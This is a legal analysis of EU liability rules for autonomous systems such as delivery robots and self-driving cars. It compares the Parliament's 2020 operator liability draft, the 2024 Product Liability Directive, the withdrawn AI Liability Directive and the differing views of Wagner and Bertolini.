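Imagine that a self-driving car injures five people, each of whom loses €1.2 million. Their combined loss is €6 million.

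| Rule | Limit for injuries | Each victim receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voss's draft | €10 million for all victims | €1.2 million |
| Adopted draft, applying Article 5(2) | €2 million for all victims | €400,000 |
| Adopted draft, following recital 16 | €2 million for each victim | €1.2 million |
| German law, automated driving | €10 million for all victims | €1.2 million |
| German law, conventional car | €5 million for all victims | €1 million |

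The adopted draft contradicts itself on whether the compensation ceiling applies to each victim or to all victims together. In recital 16, the Parliament justified the low ceiling by saying that it concerned harm to a single person, and Article 5(1) likewise refers to the injury of "an affected person". But Article 5(2) reduces each victim's compensation when the combined total exceeds the maximum.

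The confusion comes from the drafting history. Voss had proposed €10 million as a total for "one or several persons", together with the pooling rule in Article 5(2). The Parliament then lowered the figure and reworded Article 5(1) for a single victim, but kept the pooling rule. It may well have intended €2 million for each victim, but a court would struggle to reach that result because Article 5(2) would then never apply. If five victims could each claim up to €2 million, their joint limit would be €10 million, and their combined claims could never exceed it.

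In another slip, which the Parliament inherited from Voss, Article 6(2) ties compensation for non-fatal injuries to the ceiling for property damage. Read literally, it would limit the five victims to €1 million in total, or €200,000 each.

Wagner also objects that the draft provides nothing for pain and suffering or for bereavement. Article 6 covers medical treatment, lost earnings and increased needs. After a death, it also covers funeral costs and maintenance for dependants. The draft compensates immaterial harm only when it results in a verifiable economic loss, which pain seldom causes. German law compensates both pain and bereavement, even under the strict liability rules for cars.

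This omission matters more in ordinary accidents than the ceilings do, because few broken legs cost €2 million. If a public health insurer pays for the treatment and the employer keeps paying wages, damages for pain may be most of what the pedestrian personally receives. Under the draft, the pedestrian would lose them, but oddly only if the robot was high-risk. Article 9 leaves compensation for unlisted systems to national law, so a German pedestrian could recover for pain from the careless operator of an unlisted robot but not, under the regulation, from the operator of a high-risk one.

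The pedestrian might also be able to bring an ordinary fault-based claim under national law, which in Germany has no ceiling and includes pain and suffering. German road traffic law expressly allows this, but the draft doesn't address it. Article 2(3) preserves claims based on contracts, product liability, consumer protection and several other fields, but doesn't list ordinary tort law. If the regulation excluded such claims, its ceilings would limit the liability of even a grossly careless operator.

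Wagner also has doubts about how the compulsory insurance would work across borders. The Parliament took motor insurance as its model but copied only the duty to insure. It left out the rules in the EU's Motor Insurance Directive that require a policy to cover the whole Union for a single premium, let victims claim directly from the insurer, and make insurers appoint a representative in every other member state. If a Belgian firm's delivery drone crashed through a greenhouse in France, the regulation would give the owner a strict liability claim against the firm, but no right to claim directly from its insurer and no representative in France to contact.

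## What became of operator liability in EU law, 2022 to 2026

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission answered the Parliament with two proposals, neither of which made operators strictly liable. The first, a new Product Liability Directive, would update manufacturers' liability for defective products. The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove and left everything else to national law. Wagner welcomed the rejection of the Parliament's approach "emphatically and without reservations".

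Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, reports a contentious discussion between the Commission's departments for justice and for the internal market before the Commission settled on manufacturer liability.

### Strict liability postponed

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) on the AI Liability Directive compared three options:

- ease the victim's burden of proof
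- ease the burden of proof and add strict liability for uses of AI with a specific risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance
- ease the burden of proof now and review later whether to add strict liability and compulsory insurance

The Commission chose to leave no-fault liability for operators to a later review. Under Article 5 of the proposed directive, it would have considered, five years after the deadline for national implementation, whether such liability was appropriate for claims against the operators of certain AI systems. Wagner found this clause unusually broad because it covered a rule that the directive did not contain. He feared that the Parliament would use the clause to bring back strict operator liability during the negotiations, a revival he called the worst of all possible outcomes.

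Neither Wagner nor the European Commission supported introducing strict operator liability, but the Commission had only postponed it, whereas Wagner rejected it in principle. Their reasons overlapped only in part. The Commission observed that most of the AI systems likely to strain existing law were not yet on the market, and that no court had yet decided a case about one, which is close to Wagner's preference for waiting until real conflicts arise. But the Commission also explained that the usual justification for strict liability is that somebody who gains from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the harm. On that view, the supermarket would be liable for harm caused by its delivery robot even though it cannot steer the robot.

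### The Product Liability Directive of 2024

The 1985 directive took about ten years to negotiate. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed on its successor in little more than a year and adopted it in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Wagner is puzzled that industry gave up the compromises of 1985 without resisting. One of his guesses is that many of the manufacturers now facing claims are in China and other non-EU countries, so European industry associations had little reason to defend them.

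| Issue | 1985 directive | 2024 directive | Wagner's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Unclear whether it is a product | Expressly a product | Right, but he would have started with standard software and left out software written for a single customer |
| Time of the defect | When the manufacturer put the product into circulation | Also later, while the manufacturer keeps control | Right, because updates can change the product after the sale |
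| Proof | The victim proves the defect and the causal link | The same, but courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume either element | A good response to the difficulty of proof |
| Amounts | Threshold of 500 ECU for property damage; states may cap total liability | No threshold and no cap | Surprised that industry did not resist |
| Business property | Not covered | Not covered | A mistake |
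| Defect | Required | Required | Right for now |

The 2024 Product Liability Directive matches most of what Wagner's critique of the Parliament's proposal implied. It makes the manufacturer the main defendant and holds it responsible for as long as it controls the product. Suppose cities start painting kerbs with a reflective coating that confuses the cameras of delivery robots already in use. The manufacturer could correct the problem with a safety update but doesn't, and a robot breaks a pedestrian's leg. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer could argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. That defence fails under the 2024 directive if the missing update was within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

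The new directive also removes most of the need for a separate category of backend operators. It treats a digital service as a component of the product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service's integration. If wrong map data cause a self-driving car to have an accident, the mapping company is therefore liable as a component maker, along with the carmaker. The Parliament had asked in 2020 for the revised directive to treat such companies as manufacturers, so on this point the Commission gave both the Parliament and Wagner roughly what they wanted.

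Wagner most regrets that the directive still protects only consumers. If a self-driving car hits a family car and a baker's delivery van, the family can claim for its car under the directive, but the baker has to rely on national law for the van. Wagner sees no good reason for the difference.

The directive's more important limit is that manufacturers still owe nothing under it without a defect. In 2024 Wagner wrote that manufacturers should bear the full costs of accidents because they decide how a machine behaves, but the directive he was praising doesn't go that far. Manufacturers also keep the development risk defence, which protects them if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence could matter a good deal for learning systems, whose mistakes can surprise even the people who built them.

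### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The AI Liability Directive was much less ambitious and would not have created any new claim. Article 3 would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, as defined in the EU's AI Act, and to presume fault if the defendant refused. Article 4 would have allowed them to presume one link in the chain of causation, between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did.

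Suppose the instructions for a high-risk delivery robot require a member of staff to monitor it in busy streets. The supermarket using the robot ignores them, and the robot swerves into a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have had to prove that nobody was monitoring the robot and that the swerve caused the injury. The court could then have presumed that the lack of monitoring led to the swerve. If the supermarket had followed the instructions, the presumption would not have helped the pedestrian. Wagner expected the presumption to have little practical effect on users because the AI Act gives them few duties to breach.

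The AI Liability Directive would mostly have duplicated the new Product Liability Directive in claims against manufacturers, since the latter offers similar help with evidence. Wagner concluded that the AI Liability Directive would matter only for losses that product liability does not cover, such as damage to business property, discrimination and purely financial harm. For example, it might have helped an applicant whom a bank's software rejected because of ethnic origin. In 2022 he described the improvement as "certainly not nothing, but also not much", and two years later he could not see an urgent case for the directive.

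The European Parliament's research service called for a stronger law in a study of 19 September 2024. According to the Parliament's summary, *AI liability directive*, the service recommended extending the proposed directive to software, general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, and replacing it with a regulation on software liability. It also discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the service criticised the proposal's analysis of the policy options as insufficient.

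But Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments, and doubts about whether AI needed its own liability rules when the Product Liability Directive was about to cover software. Wagner had raised the same doubt in 2022. The Parliament was divided. In February 2025, Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reported that Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of its internal market committee, rejected the whole text.

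That month the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". In April Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the decision before the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. She argued that member states implement directives in different ways and said she preferred regulations (Euronews, 2025). The argument was odd because the Parliament had asked for a regulation in 2020 and the Commission had proposed a directive instead.

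Bertolini (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* that Axel Voss, again the member in charge of the file, wanted to keep working on the proposal. Many other members also criticised the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*. The Commission nevertheless formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. This removed the review in Article 5, the only route back to strict operator liability that the Commission had offered.

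### Bertolini's case for strict operator liability

Andrea Bertolini, an associate professor of private law, wrote his study for the Legal Affairs Committee, which published it on 24 July 2025. He had recommended strict liability to the same committee in 2020, and in the new study he again proposes it for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim.

Bertolini begins with the poor record of the 1985 directive. An evaluation for the Commission found only 798 court cases in 25 member states between 2001 and 2016, or about 50 a year. Claimants won no more than 60% of the cases that courts decided under the directive, mainly because they struggled to prove the defect and the causal link. These figures omit claims that insurers settled out of court, so they are a poor guide to how many victims received money. Bertolini expects AI to make proof harder still. After an accident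 involving a partly automated car, for example, the driver, the owner, the manufacturer or the provider of the car's network connection might be responsible. Finding out which one can cost more than an ordinary claim is worth, so he expects victims to sue whoever is the easiest target.

The 2024 directive also continues to exclude compensation for damage to the defective product itself, a gap that Wagner considers serious. The product may be the most valuable thing an accident destroys. In an Italian case from 2016, a camper van worth more than €70,000 caught fire, and the court would consider compensation only for the belongings inside. The owner of a self-driving car that steers into a guard rail would have the same problem.

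Bertolini's last reason is that without a European rule, each member state will develop its own. Businesses would then face many different regimes, and governments would become reluctant to give up the rules their courts had got used to. He therefore regards the absence of EU legislation as a cause of overregulation.

None of this answers Wagner's point that operators have little control over how an autonomous machine behaves. Bertolini replies that liability rules do little to prevent accidents anyway. He sees no evidence that product liability has led manufacturers to invest more in safety, and credits safety regulation and concern for reputation instead. If he is right, it matters less whether the person who pays could have prevented the accident. The law should then choose somebody who can compensate victims quickly, buy insurance and spread the cost among customers, such as a supermarket.

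The evidence does not quite support this conclusion. A rule that produces 50 court cases a year across 25 countries may fail to deter manufacturers because victims rarely enforce it. That would be a reason to make claims against manufacturers easier, as the 2024 directive does, rather than to stop caring about incentives.

Bertolini's better reply is that operators can pass the cost on to the manufacturer. If one software fault injured 200 pedestrians, each of whom lost €3,000, and proving the fault cost €50,000, no pedestrian would sue the manufacturer alone. A supermarket chain that had compensated them all would have lost €600,000 and would have good reason to sue. It would also know the robots well and could threaten to buy its next fleet elsewhere. Strict operator liability could therefore make the manufacturer pay more often than direct claims do, although collective actions by victims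 might have the same effect.

This works only if the robot was defective or the supermarket chain has negotiated a contract that makes the manufacturer pay. When a robot that meets the required standard still injures someone, the chain bears the cost of an accident it could have avoided only by using the robot less. In such cases, Bertolini largely puts compensation ahead of the control argument rather than answering it.

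### Who would Bertolini's operator be?

Bertolini defines the operator as the person who controls the system's operation and benefits from it by offering products or services. He mainly has in mind the last business to come into contact with the victim, such as the supermarket in the case of the pedestrian with the broken leg.

However, he would prefer to match the AI Act by using its terms "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Each would be strictly liable for its own activities.

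Under these definitions, someone who uses a self-driving car privately is not a deployer and would owe nothing under Bertolini's rule. Wagner compares the owner of such a car to a bus passenger. If the car hit a cyclist, the provider, usually the manufacturer, would have to pay even if the car had no defect. Wagner considered that too radical in 2022. Bertolini would therefore be tougher than Wagner on manufacturers when it comes to private cars, and their main disagreement is about businesses such as the supermarket.

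The proposal is less simple than the phrase "single operator" suggests. Bertolini thinks victims could easily tell whether to sue the provider or the deployer, because they would know whether they had used a branded product or dealt with a business that used the system. That is true of customers, but a bystander may have done neither. He also suggests that joint and several liability could give victims extra protection, although he criticises the Parliament for relying on it.

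### His verdict on the 2020 draft

Bertolini calls the Parliament's draft the only legislative text so far to adopt the approach he favours. He would keep the core of Article 4, under which force majeure is the operator's only defence. He mainly objects that the draft allowed one system to have several operators and made them jointly and severally liable.

Bertolini illustrates the problem with a man who has two bionic arms and dies when he drives into an obstacle. The man may have made a mistake, the software may have misread his nerve signals, or a technician may have maintained the arms badly. Bertolini reads the draft as making each operator liable only if the risk under its own control caused the accident. The man's family would still have to find out the cause or sue everyone who might be responsible.

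The draft's wording does not really support this reading, because Article 4 makes the operator liable for any harm caused by the system's activity, whichever operator controlled the relevant risk. Bertolini also considers this possibility, and his objection to it is stronger. Every operator would have to insure against the whole risk, so customers would pay for several policies against the same accident, a waste that making a single operator liable would avoid.

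Wagner also opposes the draft's ceilings on compensation, because €2 million may be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a crash involving several people. He would not exclude non-financial losses such as pain. He would also drop the separate regime for systems that are not high-risk, because the definition of AI is so broad that it could include a smart toothbrush.

Bertolini's own boundary is not much better. He would apply strict liability to systems the AI Act classifies as high-risk, though he concedes that this classification does not measure how dangerous they are. Two industrial robots may use similar AI to avoid obstacles, yet only one may count as high-risk because of the certification rules it falls under. An injured worker's right to compensation should hardly depend on those rules. Bertolini suggests an official procedure to confirm each system's status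 in advance, which would clarify the boundary without making it more sensible.

He also overstates the support for his position when he calls expert opinion unanimous. The experts the EU institutions consulted may all have agreed, but he notes in a footnote that Wagner disagreed.

If strict liability proved politically impossible, Bertolini would accept fault-based liability for high-risk systems, with the operator having to prove it was not at fault. He ranked withdrawing the AI Liability Directive below both options but above adopting the Commission's text unchanged, because a weak directive would hinder a better law. He and Wagner agreed that the Commission's text offered victims little. They disagreed about what should replace it, and the Commission withdrew it without a replacement.

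### The law in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their law into line with the new Product Liability Directive. Germany, for instance, must drop its €85 million cap on product liability. If a state misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer. National courts can only interpret existing law consistently with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows.

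The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. A delivery robot sold in 2025 will generally stay under the 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

Operator liability still depends on where the accident happens. In France the pedestrian with the broken leg has a strict liability claim against the supermarket, whereas in Germany the claim will usually depend on fault. Wagner expects the AI Act's duties to influence what courts regard as careful conduct, which may make fault easier to establish, but only if the supermarket has breached one of those duties.
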